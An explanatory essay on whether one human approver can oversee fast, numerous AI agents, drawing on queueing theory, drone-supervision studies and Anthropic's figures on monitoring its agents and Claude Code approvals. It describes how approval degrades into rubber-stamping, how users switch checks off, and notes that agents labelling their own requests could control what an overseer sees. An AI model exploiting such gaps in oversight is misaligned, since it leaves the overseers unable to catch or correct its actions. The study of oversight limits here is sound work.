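# A single human approver as a bottleneck for machine-speed AI

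## What does it mean for one person to approve what AI systems do?

Human approval of AI actions means that an AI system proposes an action and a person, the approver, must agree before it happens. Programmers work this way with software that writes and runs code, and armed forces do so with software that picks out possible targets. The approver is usually an employee or an officer with a limited job. Approval becomes a political matter when the approver is a head of state, or anyone else who means to direct a very large number of AI systems personally, because the systems can produce requests far faster than one person can read them.

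People often call the arrangement "human in the loop". Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the phrase to aviation, where the human is meant to prevent harm; the debate on autonomous weapons, where the human authorises grave acts; and machine learning, where human responses become training data. Someone using an AI agent today may fill all three roles at once while also trying to do their own work.

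An AI agent is a language model (a program that has learned to produce text) inside software that lets it plan a step, take it, look at the result and plan again. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) calls the software that turns the model's text into actions the "harness". An approval checkpoint can be placed in the harness, because when the model writes "pay the invoice", no money moves until the harness acts on it.

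### One request, from proposal to action

Suppose an agent handles a company's bills and proposes to pay a supplier €40,000. The harness checks the proposal against rules the company wrote beforehand. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a filter in which deny rules block dangerous actions, allow rules let low-risk actions through, and the rest go to a person. An allow rule is a standing rule, meaning an instruction set in advance that lets a machine act within limits without asking. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends sending an action to a person if it is irreversible (such as an email, a file deletion or a purchase), if it costs more than a set limit, or if its estimated chance of success is too low. A €40,000 payment is hard to reverse and over the limit in most companies, so it would go to a person.

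The agent pauses, and the harness sends the finance director a message. She is in a meeting and opens her messages twenty minutes later. Two other requests came in earlier, and she spends five minutes on each. She then spends five minutes on this one, checking that there was an order, that the goods arrived and that the bank details match. If she approves, the harness makes the payment and the agent goes on to its next step. If she refuses, no money moves, and any correction she types is added to the text the agent works from, so the agent may change its plan.

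Approval latency is the time from a request for approval to the decision on it. In the finance director's case it was thirty-five minutes, five of which were spent on the request itself. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, divided the same kind of delay into three parts in a study of operators who each supervised four simulated drones. A drone may wait because the operator has not noticed that it needs anything, because other drones are ahead of it, or because the operator is still working out what to do with it. For the finance director, these waits were twenty, ten and five minutes. Queues form, they argue, because people can solve only one demanding problem at a time, however fast they switch between problems. In their simulation, failure to notice accounted for most of the waiting. They were studying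 fan-out, the number of machines one person can effectively direct at once, which falls as waiting time increases.

Review capacity is the number of requests an approver can properly examine in a given time. At five minutes each, the finance director can examine twelve an hour if she does nothing else. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which discusses the review of AI output in fields where errors have serious consequences, counts only reviewer time "at the required depth", so an approver does not double her capacity by halving her reading time. That depth can be considerable, since according to Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, an approver of agent actions has to judge each decision as an expert in the task would, keep track of a plan with many steps, and foresee side effects.

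### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers call the finance director's arrangement management by consent, in which the machine proposes an action and nothing happens until a human agrees. In management by exception, the machine acts unless a human vetoes the action within a limited time. These are levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale of automation, which runs from a computer that offers no help (level 1) to one that decides everything and ignores the human (level 10).

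Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that consent and exception differ in kind, despite their neighbouring numbers, because they lead to different results when the human does nothing. If the finance director is ill for a week, no invoices are paid under consent, while under exception they are all paid, including the fraudulent ones. Baum and Laux therefore call the human a gate under consent and a switch under exception. By their definition, a person whose signature is compulsory is still a gate even if they have never refused to sign, because nothing would have happened without the signature. The definition establishes who could have stopped an act, but not whether the signer gave the matter any thought.

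Military writers describe the same distinction between consent and exception as having a human "in the loop" or "on the loop". An opinion piece on Ukraine in The Cipher Brief gives the usual definitions. A weapon with a human in the loop applies force only when a human authorises it. With a human on the loop, the weapon needs no authorisation, but someone supervises it and can override it. With the human out of the loop, it fires without authorisation, supervision or intervention.

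The definitions of these terms vary. Baum and Laux also use "on the loop" for a manager who reads the logs once a week and adjusts the settings, and even for someone who only sets limits in advance and never watches. Under the military definition, a weapon controlled only by such limits would be out of the loop. The military usage is more useful for asking who controls a particular act, because it depends on whether a person can still stop that act before it takes effect.

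It also helps to apply the labels to individual decisions rather than whole machines. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change, chooses its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency before the driver can react, so the driver has a different role in each decision. Software agents are similar. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how engineers build such systems, treats autonomy as a setting that an operator can adjust for each tool and task, and reports that most systems in production let a human approve or reject the agent's proposals at some point.

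People can exercise more or less control over an automated system than its written rules specify. In an experiment by Ruff and colleagues, summarised by Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, drone operators had a period in which to veto the automation before it went ahead. When a notice told them what the automation was about to do, they did it themselves by hand, so management by exception became something close to management by consent. The opposite drift is more worrying. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if approvals are a formality, the system is in effect more autonomous than the policy states. It proposes using approval latency, and how often reviewers edit or reject what they get, as evidence of whether this is happening.

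An approver's response time does not by itself show whether they read the request. A two-second answer may mean the case was easy, but an approver who answers every request in two seconds is probably not reading them. This can result from approval fatigue, the decline in attention that follows repeated requests for approval, or from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it.

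### Too many requests, or too little time

A thirty-five-minute wait for approval doesn't matter to a supplier who expects payment within a month, but it is far too long if the request is to shoot down an approaching drone. The important measure is tempo, the rate at which a force or organisation decides and acts, compared with its opponent or its surroundings. According to The Company Leader's *understanding the tempo of reconnaissance* (2019), US Army doctrine defines tempo as the speed and rhythm of operations "with respect to the enemy". The Marine Corps concludes, in doctrine quoted in the Marine Corps Association's *MCDP 1, Warfighting, Revisited*, that a force that operates at a faster tempo than its enemy gains an advantage in time.

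Approval can fail to keep up with the tempo for two quite different reasons, and the remedy for one does nothing for the other.

A capacity limit means that there are too many requests for one person to review. Ukraine's Avengers system, which searches drone and camera footage for Russian equipment, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, according to The Cipher Brief, and humans validate the targets. That is one every fifty seconds around the clock, more than any one person could look at. If each took five minutes to review (an assumption, and perhaps a generous one), the work would come to 1,000 hours a week, which twenty-five people could do in forty-hour weeks. The real load may well be lighter, since 12,000 is a maximum and an army does not want to strike everything it can see. Adding approvers solves a capacity limit if they are competent and their requests do not depend on one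 another.

A latency limit means that any human is too slow. The same article describes Octopus, a Ukrainian interceptor drone that destroys attacking drones in mid-air. It can fire within fractions of a second under rules of engagement that commanders set beforehand, and nobody approves the individual interception. Adding more approvers would not help, because each would still need seconds to see what was on the screen. The emergency brake in Baum and Laux's car is a peacetime example of the same limit.

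One way to tell the limits apart is to suppose that an unlimited number of approvers were available, all alert and at their desks. Requests would no longer wait to be noticed or queue behind others, but a competent person would still need time to understand each one and decide. If that time alone is longer than the situation allows, the limit is latency.

Lateness alone does not show whether the limit is capacity or latency. If a request must be settled within ten minutes and takes five to read, one approver can handle it in time, but not if two others of the same length are ahead of it. That is a capacity limit, and a second approver would have fixed it. In other cases nothing looks urgent, yet more approvers would not help. If an agent works through 200 steps, each depending on the result of the one before, and a person reads for a minute at every step, the agent will wait 200 minutes whether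 the company employs one approver or fifty, because there is never more than one request to read. That delay is also a latency limit if a rival's agent does the same job without stopping.

How much of this affects the top of a large organisation is debatable. NATO C2COE, the alliance's centre of expertise on command and control, holds that speed matters for "the sensor and the shooter", while tempo matters at the operational and strategic levels. At those levels, it argues, the quality and timing of assessments are important, and rushing the decision itself gains nothing. If that is right, a head of state can leave split-second decisions to others and lose little. But one person's capacity would still be limited, and the head of state would be relying on other people to make those decisions.

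### The political question

Rulers have always needed other people to act for them, and those soldiers, officials and workers can refuse, stall or leak. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) notes that even dictators depend on such people, and suggests that AI far more capable than today's could end the dependence. A sceptic can reply that one person cannot direct so much activity alone. If a million AI systems replaced a million officials, somebody would still have to tell them what to do, and if each important act needed the ruler's personal consent, the acts would queue for approval.

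*The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) gives the sceptic some support, though it is about software agents in organisations, not states. Agents can multiply and work in parallel but a human reviewer cannot, so once decisions arrive much faster than anyone can verify them, approval is still formally required but no longer decides anything. Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what is decided. A ruler who signs ten thousand orders a day unread keeps all of the formal authority but little real authority.

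A ruler need not want to approve everything, so the sceptic's point leaves the question open. Many autocrats have been content to decide the few matters they cared about and leave the rest to frightened subordinates. The dispute is over whether a ruler who wants to direct many AI systems personally must hand over real-time authority, meaning the power to decide each case as it comes up. If so, it is also over who or what receives that authority, and how much power goes with it.

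One candidate is the standing rule. Rules work at machine speed and need none of the ruler's attention once they exist, so they ease both the capacity and latency limits, but somebody has to write them before knowing what will happen. Another candidate is the deputy, a human with authority to approve in the ruler's place. Enough deputies can remove a capacity limit but not a latency limit, although a deputy on the spot saves the time it takes to reach the ruler, which may be most of the delay. Armed forces sometimes arrange this through predelegation, which gives subordinates authority in advance for use if the leader cannot decide in time. The drawback for an aspiring autocrat is that deputies can disobey.

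The remaining option is an AI deputy, a system that approves or refuses actions on the ruler's behalf. It could in principle be as fast as the systems it judges and as numerous as the work requires, and it would not have a human general's personal ambitions. But the ruler could check only a small sample of its decisions, because there would be too many for one person to review, which is why the ruler needed a deputy in the first place.

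## How many decisions can one person approve, and how long do the others wait?

Suppose a ruler spends ten hours a day on approvals and six minutes on each request. She can then decide ten requests an hour, or 100 a day. Ten hours leaves little time for her other work, and six minutes is roughly what the finance director needed to check one invoice. The same arithmetic works with other assumptions.

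### Volume times review time

Hiroki Naito gives the general form of this calculation in *Flow-by-Flow* as V × L ≤ C. V is the number of items that need review in a given period, L is the reviewer time each item needs, and C is the reviewer time available in that period. For the ruler, 100 requests at six minutes each take 600 minutes, which is exactly the time she has.

Naito calls the constraint "an uncalibrated hypothesis". A six-minute review can't be done in five minutes, so the open question is whether real institutions have a stable L and C that could be measured. His best evidence comes from patent offices. When a promotion leaves examiners fewer hours for each application, they search less and grant more patents, and on average those patents are less likely to be valid.

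Suppose 400 requests reach the ruler each day. At six minutes each, they need forty hours of review, and she has ten. She must either decide only 100 a day, so that the backlog grows by 300 daily, or spend just ninety seconds on each request. Naito recommends that institutions choose the backlog, because everyone can see it and argue about it, whereas a decline in the quality of review is hard to see.

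The ruler herself might not notice the decline. Suppose 2% of requests are bad and a six-minute review catches 90% of the bad ones. At 100 requests a day, she gets twenty bad requests in ten days, stops eighteen and lets two through. At 400 a day, she gets eighty in the same period. If a ninety-second review catches only half of them, she stops forty and lets forty through. She looks more vigilant because she has stopped more than twice as many bad requests, but twenty times as many have got past her. (The catch rates are invented; the next section covers how people perform under load.) Naito argues more generally that institutions learn from the errors they detect and get no such warning from the ones they miss.

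Naito doubts that better AI would save the approver much time. He divides L into working out what kind of statement one is looking at, judging whether it is right, and acting on the judgment. A more accurate model mainly shortens the judging, largely because people check less when errors are rare, and leaves the other two much as they were. I think his argument is only partly right for a ruler's approvals, since acting on a yes may take a single click. It is stronger for the first step. Someone who sees only invoices knows what to look for before opening the next one, but a general-purpose agent's next request could be about anything.

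### Why waits grow before the limit

Requests can face long delays even when the approver has time to spare. If an average of nine requests reach her each hour and she can decide ten, she has about six minutes of each hour free, but in the simplest mathematical model of a queue, the average request still takes an hour to get its decision.

| Requests per hour | Share of her time in use | Average time to a decision | Average number undecided |
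|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 12 minutes | 1 |
| 8 | 80% | 30 minutes | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 hour | 9 |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 hours | 99 |

Requests wait because the approver can't save up idle time. When no request is waiting, her free minutes are lost, and when four arrive together, three have to wait. The less spare capacity she has, the longer a backlog takes to clear. Say she can handle ten requests an hour and has fallen ten behind. If five new requests arrive each hour, she clears the backlog in two hours. If 9.9 arrive each hour, she gains only a tenth of a request an hour and needs a hundred hours.

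The formula behind the table is short:

average time to a decision = 1 / (service rate − arrival rate)

The service rate here is ten requests an hour. A new request has to wait for the requests ahead of it and then for its own review, so if there are N ahead on average, the average total time T is (N + 1) / service rate. By Little's law, the average number of requests in a queue equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each one spends there, so N = arrival rate × T. Substituting this for N and solving for T gives the formula, T = 1 / (service rate − arrival rate).

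The waits in the table hold only if one reviewer takes requests in order and never stops, and nobody withdraws a request. Requests must also arrive at random, independently of each other, at a steady average rate. Review times must average six minutes, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. If every review took exactly six minutes, the wait before review would halve, and at nine requests an hour the average time from request to decision would be 33 minutes. If requests came in bunches, which seems likely when hundreds of agents run into the same obstacle at once, the waits would be longer.

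The ten-hour figure is a long-run average, and at 99% of capacity a queue that starts empty takes months of unbroken work to reach it. An approver who started every morning with no backlog would never see a delay that long.

She will start each day with a backlog, though, because the agents keep sending requests overnight. Suppose three requests arrive every hour, day and night. That makes 72 a day, which is within her limit of 100. If she worked around the clock, the average request would get its decision in under nine minutes. But she is away for fourteen hours, and 42 requests pile up. While she works through them, three new ones arrive for every ten she decides, so she needs six hours to catch up. Over the whole day, the average request waits nearly six hours for its decision, even ignoring bunching. Five requests an hour, which gave 12 minutes in the table, now comes to 120 a day, more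 than she can decide.

Sorting requests by urgency helps most when few of them are urgent. Suppose that one of the nine requests that arrive each hour is urgent, and that the approver takes it as soon as she finishes the one in front of her. Urgent requests then get a decision in 12 minutes on average and the others in 66, compared with 60 for all requests without sorting. If half the requests are marked urgent, those take 16 minutes and the rest take 104.

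Sorting requests by urgency works even when more arrive than one person can review. If twenty requests arrive each hour and one is urgent, the urgent ones still get a decision in under 13 minutes, while the backlog of routine requests grows by ten an hour and many of them never get a decision. An overloaded ruler could therefore still decide the few requests that matter most to her, provided that somebody picks them out. Doing this herself would use up review time, but if the agents label their own requests, they control what she sees first.

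### How many agents can one person direct?

Robotics researchers came at the same limit by counting machines. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, started from the share of a person's attention that one robot uses up. Say a robot works for 30 minutes before it needs its operator, who then spends five minutes on it. It uses five minutes in every 35, or a seventh of her time, so she can keep seven of them going. While the first one works she deals with the other six, and she gets back to it just as it needs her again. The general formula for fan-out is:

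fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine performs acceptably without human attention. Interaction time is how long a person needs to get it performing acceptably again. A car has almost no neglect time, so its fan-out, the number of machines one person can operate at once, is one.

If each of the ruler's agents works for an hour and then needs a six-minute review, the fan-out is eleven. If she takes on 100 agents anyway, the queue can't grow without end as the earlier one could, because an agent sends no further requests while it waits for consent. But she still decides only ten requests an hour, so each agent gets a decision once every ten hours, working for one hour and sitting idle for nine. The 89 extra agents add almost nothing to the work done.

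Faster agents don't help either, if they need approval just as often for a given piece of work. An agent that runs ten times as fast finishes its hour's work in six minutes, and the fan-out drops from eleven to two, so the ruler still gets ten pieces of work an hour. Conversely, Olsen and Goodrich noticed that a slower robot can be left alone for longer, so it looks easier to manage although it gets less done. The ruler gets more output for each hour of approving only if each approval covers more work, but such approvals can also take more time. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that takes its instructions in formal logic and then runs unaided for a long time, where writing the instructions could take the operator more time than she saves. Similarly, a plan for a week's work takes longer to read than an invoice.

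The formula was also optimistic. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood tried measuring neglect time in advance by giving a simulated robot a random goal and timing how long it kept going. These times were much longer than people actually left robots alone, because users stepped in early when they saw a dead end coming and often gave a robot only short tasks because they didn't trust it with longer ones. Olsen and Wood also expected interaction time to rise with the number of robots, since the operator has more of them to monitor and has to recall each one's situation when she switches to it.

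Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, pointed to a further omission, the time that a machine waits before its operator turns to it. (UAVs are drones.) They added this waiting time to the denominator:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If the machines with 30 minutes of neglect time and five minutes of interaction time each also wait two minutes in the queue and eight minutes unnoticed, the fan-out falls from seven to three (30 / 15 + 1).

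When Cummings and Mitchell included waiting times from an experiment with four simulated drones in their model, the predicted capacity of one operator fell by between 36% and 67%. The smallest drop was for the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Even this management by exception left a good deal of waiting, because operators failed to notice when a drone needed them for something else. In another version, the computer predicted bottlenecks and suggested ways to avoid them. Operators became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that their drones waited as long as those of operators who had only a table of times. The experiment had twelve participants, three for each version, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against applying the results to other fields. I would trust the finding that waiting reduces capacity, but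 not the exact percentages.

The most recent revision, *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025), argues that "neglect time" mixes up how long a machine can work alone with how long the person thinks it can. Suppose an agent can run for 30 minutes. If the approver doesn't trust it and checks after ten minutes, she can handle only three such agents by the original formula, however capable they are. If she trusts it too much and comes back after an hour, it stands idle for half that time. On this account, the machine's ability sets the maximum number of agents she can handle, and the actual number falls further below that maximum as her estimate becomes less accurate.

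In their study, both older formulas overestimated fan-out and the new one did better. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) reports the same advantage in a different, less predictable setting. These tests are very different from governing, or even from handling invoices. Perkins, Sevil and Johnson (2025), in *A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed*, describe simulations built for this kind of research, in which a player sends robots to fetch the keys that open a series of locks. The player learns within minutes whether a robot managed by itself, but a ruler might wait years to learn whether she was right to leave an agent alone, so I expect her estimates to be worse.

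One person can get past this limit by commanding machines in groups. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, 2025) concludes from three experiments that grouping is necessary at large scale, and that it makes the individual machines harder to observe and direct. An approver who accepts one plan for a thousand agents can manage more of them, but no longer sees what each one does.

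### What extra capacity buys

She might prefer to enlarge her capacity, with better tools or by sharing the work with deputies. Naito worked out how long such gains last if the load grows by a fixed percentage every year. Say 50 requests a day reach her now and the number grows by 30% a year. It passes her limit of 100 after 2.6 years. If she doubles the limit to 200, the load passes that after 5.3 years, so the doubling has bought her another 2.6 years. That is simply the time the load takes to double, and the next doubling of capacity would buy the same again at twice the cost. In general:

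time gained = ln(factor by which capacity rises) / ln(1 + growth rate)

Because of the logarithm, even large efforts delay the overload only modestly. Multiplying capacity by ten delays it by 8.8 years. Cutting the load permanently by 95%, say by shortening a six-minute review to 18 seconds without losing anything, delays it by 11.4 years. If she hires steadily and adds another 100 decisions a day to her capacity every year, the load still exceeds it in the thirteenth year. Slowing the load's growth works better relative to the effort. Reducing it from 30% to 15% a year extends the original 2.6 years to five. To keep up permanently, capacity has to grow by at least the same percentage as the load, and Naito doesn't think institutions can train people as fast as AI output grows.

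The 30% is an illustration, and the real figure could be much higher. Naito mentions that the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and that the trade press linked the surge to drafting with AI. One month is weak evidence of a trend. But if a load grew tenfold in a year, doubling review capacity would offset less than four months of growth.

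There is a good objection to applying any of this to a ruler. Naito limits his argument to fields where anyone may submit, such as patents, court filings and scientific papers, so the number of submissions isn't tied to what reviewers can manage. He excludes a hospital with a fixed staff that uses AI for diagnosis, because the hospital controls its caseload and the volume follows from that. The ruler's own agents look more like the hospital. She decides how many to run, and as far as the mathematics goes, she could run eleven and approve everything they do.

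So the growth result constrains the ruler only if she wants more done each year, or if rivals leave her little choice. In Naito's model, if the load grows at a compound rate, the share that gets reviewed must fall towards zero at the same rate to keep the backlog bounded. A ruler who works at full capacity today and personally approves everything would be approving about 7% after ten years of 30% annual growth.

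### Thirty thousand agents

Some organisations already run far more than eleven agents. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had about 30,000 doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, Soni reported for Reuters in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, describes how it oversees its own agents.

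If each agent asked for approval once an hour, there would be 30,000 requests an hour. At ten requests an hour each, 3,000 reviewers would have to be at work at any moment. If the agents ran day and night and the reviewers kept the ruler's ten-hour day, this would take 7,200 people with no days off. These figures assume that reviewers are busy all the time, but studies cited by Cummings and Mitchell found that operators do markedly worse once they are busy more than 70% of the time. Keeping below that would raise the 3,000 to about 4,300. A ruler who decided every request alone would need 300 ten-hour days to decide one hour's requests.

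One request an hour is a cautious guess at how often agents do something that might need approval. Anthropic counted more than a billion agent decisions in August. If they all came from those 30,000 agents, each agent made about 45 an hour. Reviewing every decision for six minutes would have required about 134,000 reviewers working at any moment. That figure is an upper extreme, because much of what a software agent does, such as opening a file or running a test, doesn't warrant a six-minute review.

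Anthropic instead has software screen every action before it takes effect, which usually takes seconds, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. The screening blocked about one decision in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in the month. Reviewing only the blocked decisions, at six minutes each, would keep three people busy around the clock. A separate system checks what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, from which about 50 cases a week go to humans. These are the company's own figures, and they don't show how many actions the software should have blocked.

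Fifty cases a week at six minutes each would take the ruler five hours, although the cases that reach the ruler presumably need longer. A queue has already formed where Anthropic's staff still check the agents' work themselves. The Decoder, reporting on an earlier Anthropic paper, wrote that human review of code had become the company's new bottleneck.

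## How does the quality of approval change under load?

The ruler's catch rates for careful and hurried reviews were assumptions. Measured figures come from volunteers who supervised simulated drones in the 2000s and from programmers and paid testers who approve AI agents' commands today.

### Four drones at two tempos

Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan measured how well twelve drone operators made decisions. Nine were US Air Force officers or belonged to an officer training programme. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each person supervised four drones in two half-hour sessions, with 19 targets to destroy in each. In one session the situation changed seven times, for example because a new target appeared or a drone broke down. In the other it changed thirteen times, sometimes two or three times within a minute.

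Each participant used one of four versions of the software, three people to a version:

- The table version listed each drone's deadlines and arrival times as text.
- The timeline version drew the same information as coloured bars.
- The prediction version added warnings of busy periods ahead and suggested which deadlines to postpone.
- The veto version used the timeline and let the computer arm and fire, subject to a 30-second veto.

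The veto version is management by exception. In the other three versions, the operator ordered every shot. None of those three was a pure case of management by consent, because the computer never proposed a shot for the operator to approve.

Tempo affected the results more consistently than the software did. At the higher tempo, operators scored lower, lost track of more and left their drones waiting longer. The four versions of the software scored about equally at the lower tempo. At the higher tempo, the veto version scored highest and had the least waiting, but its lead in the score was statistically significant only over the prediction version, not over the plain table.

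The most serious mistake an operator could make was to destroy a target after headquarters had taken it off the list. The study's summary calls these friendly targets and reports that operators using management by exception destroyed more of them. But there were only eight such strikes in the whole experiment, one at the lower tempo and seven at the higher. Operators nominally had two chances each to make the mistake in the slower session and three in the faster one, so the error rate rose from about 4% (1 in 24) to about 19% (7 in 36). The increase with tempo is statistically significant, but the differences between versions are not. The people who worked from the table and fired by hand made the most wrong strikes, followed by the veto group. So the experiment is some evidence that load makes people authorise things they should have stopped, and very weak evidence that a veto is more dangerous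 than direct control.

Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan think the two groups went wrong for different reasons. People with the table had learned to scan the screens in a fixed pattern, which kept the workload bearable but made their actions automatic. People with the veto left the firing to the computer and didn't monitor it enough. Yet they answered messages from headquarters as slowly as the people with the table did, which suggests that they had no more attention to spare. The computer did part of their job, but following what it was about to do also took work. The veto group understood the current situation better than the others but was no better at predicting what would happen next.

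Lost awareness, where a drone needed help and the operator had not realised it, accounted for 63% of waiting time at the lower tempo and 72% at the higher, though that increase could be chance. The share spent queueing behind other drones rose from 5% to 11%. More automation can shorten queues and reduce the handling each drone needs, but Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan argue that it cannot eliminate lost awareness, so there will always be a limit to how many machines one person can supervise. They also found that operators whose lost awareness caused more waiting scored lower (a correlation of −0.89). Part of that correlation comes from how the two were measured, since a missed target both added 30 seconds to the waiting time and lowered the score.

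Overwhelmed operators either gave up on a drone or tried to keep all four going. One man gave up on a drone after losing track of it. It circled a target for more than seven minutes and missed the last three targets on its route, but he ran two of the others almost exactly to plan. Another man tried to keep all four going. He left two of them circling for minutes, sent one through a danger zone and missed targets with the rest. Once he abandoned one drone, he did much better with the other three. Two examples are weak evidence, but they fit Naito's advice that an overloaded institution should accept a visible backlog and keep up the standard of its reviews.

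### What the capacity estimates count

Other experiments on how many machines one operator can handle have given answers from one to twelve. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni, Mercier and colleagues, 2007) collects these estimates and works out roughly how much the human decided in each study. All the studies automated the basic flying, but they differed in whether the operator or the automation chose the routes and made mission decisions, such as which target to attack.

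| Machines | Most that one operator handled | Who chose the routes | Who made mission decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small drone, basic controls | 1 | Human | Human |
| Small drones with autopilot | 2 | Computer, with human consent | Human |
| Simulated drones (Ruff and others) | 4 | Computer, with consent or veto | Computer, with consent |
| Combat drones (Dunlap) | 4 | Computer, with consent | Computer, with consent |
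| Combat drones (Cummings and others) | 5 | Computer, with consent | Human choosing from options, or consenting |
| Search munitions | 8 | Computer alone | Computer, with consent or veto |
| Tomahawk missiles | 12 | Computer alone | Computer, with consent |

Operators managed eight munitions or twelve missiles only when the computer handled the routes without asking. The missile operators still had to consent to mission decisions but had little else to approve. The munitions also relied on abilities not yet in service, such as choosing among themselves which one should attack. For a ruler, the missile figure suggests that one person can keep a veto or a right of consent over the big decisions of a dozen machines if she gives up approving the small ones.

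The estimates also depend on how much loss of performance counts as acceptable. In most of the studies, expert observers judged whether the operators were coping, without measuring performance against a common standard. When Cummings, Nehme and Crandall added up the costs of fuel, missed targets and delay for combat drones, the best number per operator was two to four, and performance fell sharply beyond about five. An operator can therefore be judged able to control five drones while doing a worse job than with three. Cummings and colleagues warn that they assigned the levels of automation afterwards, to simulations designed for other purposes, and that it isn't clear how to compare the studies meaningfully.

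The studies disagree about whether consent or exception gives better decisions. Ruff and colleagues found that, with up to four drones, consent produced the best performance scores, the best awareness of the situation and the most trust. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, also with four drones, got the best scores from exception. The designs may explain the difference, since the prediction version in Mitchell's study, which the team considered closest to Ruff's consent condition, tempted operators to keep rearranging the schedule. Cummings and colleagues think consent overloads people when there are many tasks, because every task needs them, while exception encourages them to stop checking.

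Requiring a person's consent doesn't prevent them from giving up checking. Dunlap tested operators with four, six and eight combat drones, using a system that proposed plans the operator could accept, reject or replace. The proposals were usually right, and operators got used to accepting them automatically. As a result of this automation bias, they destroyed more objects that were not targets when more of the work was automated. The design based on the experiments limited each operator to four drones. Cummings and colleagues see the same bias in the Iraq war, when US Patriot missile crews failed to veto attacks on two friendly aircraft.

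Reliability can make this worse. People learn to ignore a machine that is often wrong, but they also learn to stop checking one that is nearly always right, because checking seems like a waste of time. An operator who accepts everything from such a machine will usually be correct, so she won't notice from her daily work that she has stopped reviewing.

### Approving what software agents do

The largest body of evidence about approval since those experiments comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. It originally used management by consent by default, asking before it ran a command or changed a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

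A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that people are careless. Most of the commands are probably harmless, as Anthropic acknowledges, and a perfectly careful approver would accept 97% of requests if only 3% deserved refusal. Finding out whether users were reading the requests required knowing in advance which ones were bad.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for what looked like an ordinary coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. At some point in each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command, which had no effect if approved. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Anthropic's screening software blocked 89% of the same commands, so most of them were recognisable as dangerous. The example of the hurried ruler, which assumed that the ruler would catch half of the bad requests, now looks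 optimistic.

The testers also got worse as they went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more earlier requests. Approval fatigue would produce this drop, but some of it may come from differences between people, if those who click fastest are also the ones who reach their fiftieth request. Fatigue doesn't explain the low early rate, though. Testers approved more than four in five dangerous commands while they were still fresh, so frequent breaks could at best keep an approver refusing 17%.

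There are reasons to discount the result. Anthropic published it to justify making automated review the default in August 2026, after introducing the feature as an option in March, in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). The testers were also working on someone else's project, where mistakes had no consequences for them. A finance director protecting her own company's money might read more closely. But people who use Claude Code for their real work often bypass the checks too. In June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and many of the rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Some 62% had at some time either turned the checks off or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands (instructions typed directly to the operating system). A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks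 off.

Anthropic studied how users' approval habits change with experience and published the results in February 2026. The Decoder reported that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By around 750 sessions, that share was above 40%, according to Blockchain News. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in roughly 9% of turns (exchanges with the agent), compared with about 5% for new users.

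These users seem to have moved from approving each step to something like management by exception. Someone who approves each step has little need to interrupt, because she can refuse, while someone who lets the agent run has to step in when it goes wrong. So the rise in interruptions suggests that experienced users still paid attention. But the figures don't show whether they interrupted at the right moments, and 91% of turns went by without an interruption. The trend may also have causes other than growing trust. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of the study's text, includes Anthropic's caution that users may just have been changing a default they never liked. People who disliked the agent's behaviour may also have given up long before their 750th session and dropped out of the comparison.

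### Does approving make people worse at it?

Fatigue wears off overnight, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that oversight also does slower damage, which they sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper draws on earlier research and reports no new experiment. It starts from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 essay on the ironies of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, and the less able they are to step in when it fails. Automation prepares people worst for the rare and difficult cases that most need a human.

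The claim that approvers lose their expertise over the years is plausible and consistent with what happened to operators of other automated systems, but no one has yet followed the approvers of AI agents for long enough to measure it. Some of the cited evidence is close to the approver's situation. One study found that experienced developers supervising coding agents trusted that an agent would follow its plan, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Other evidence is more remote, such as measurements of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Writing an essay with help is quite different from judging whether a payment is legitimate, and lower brain connectivity during the writing doesn't show a lasting loss of skill.

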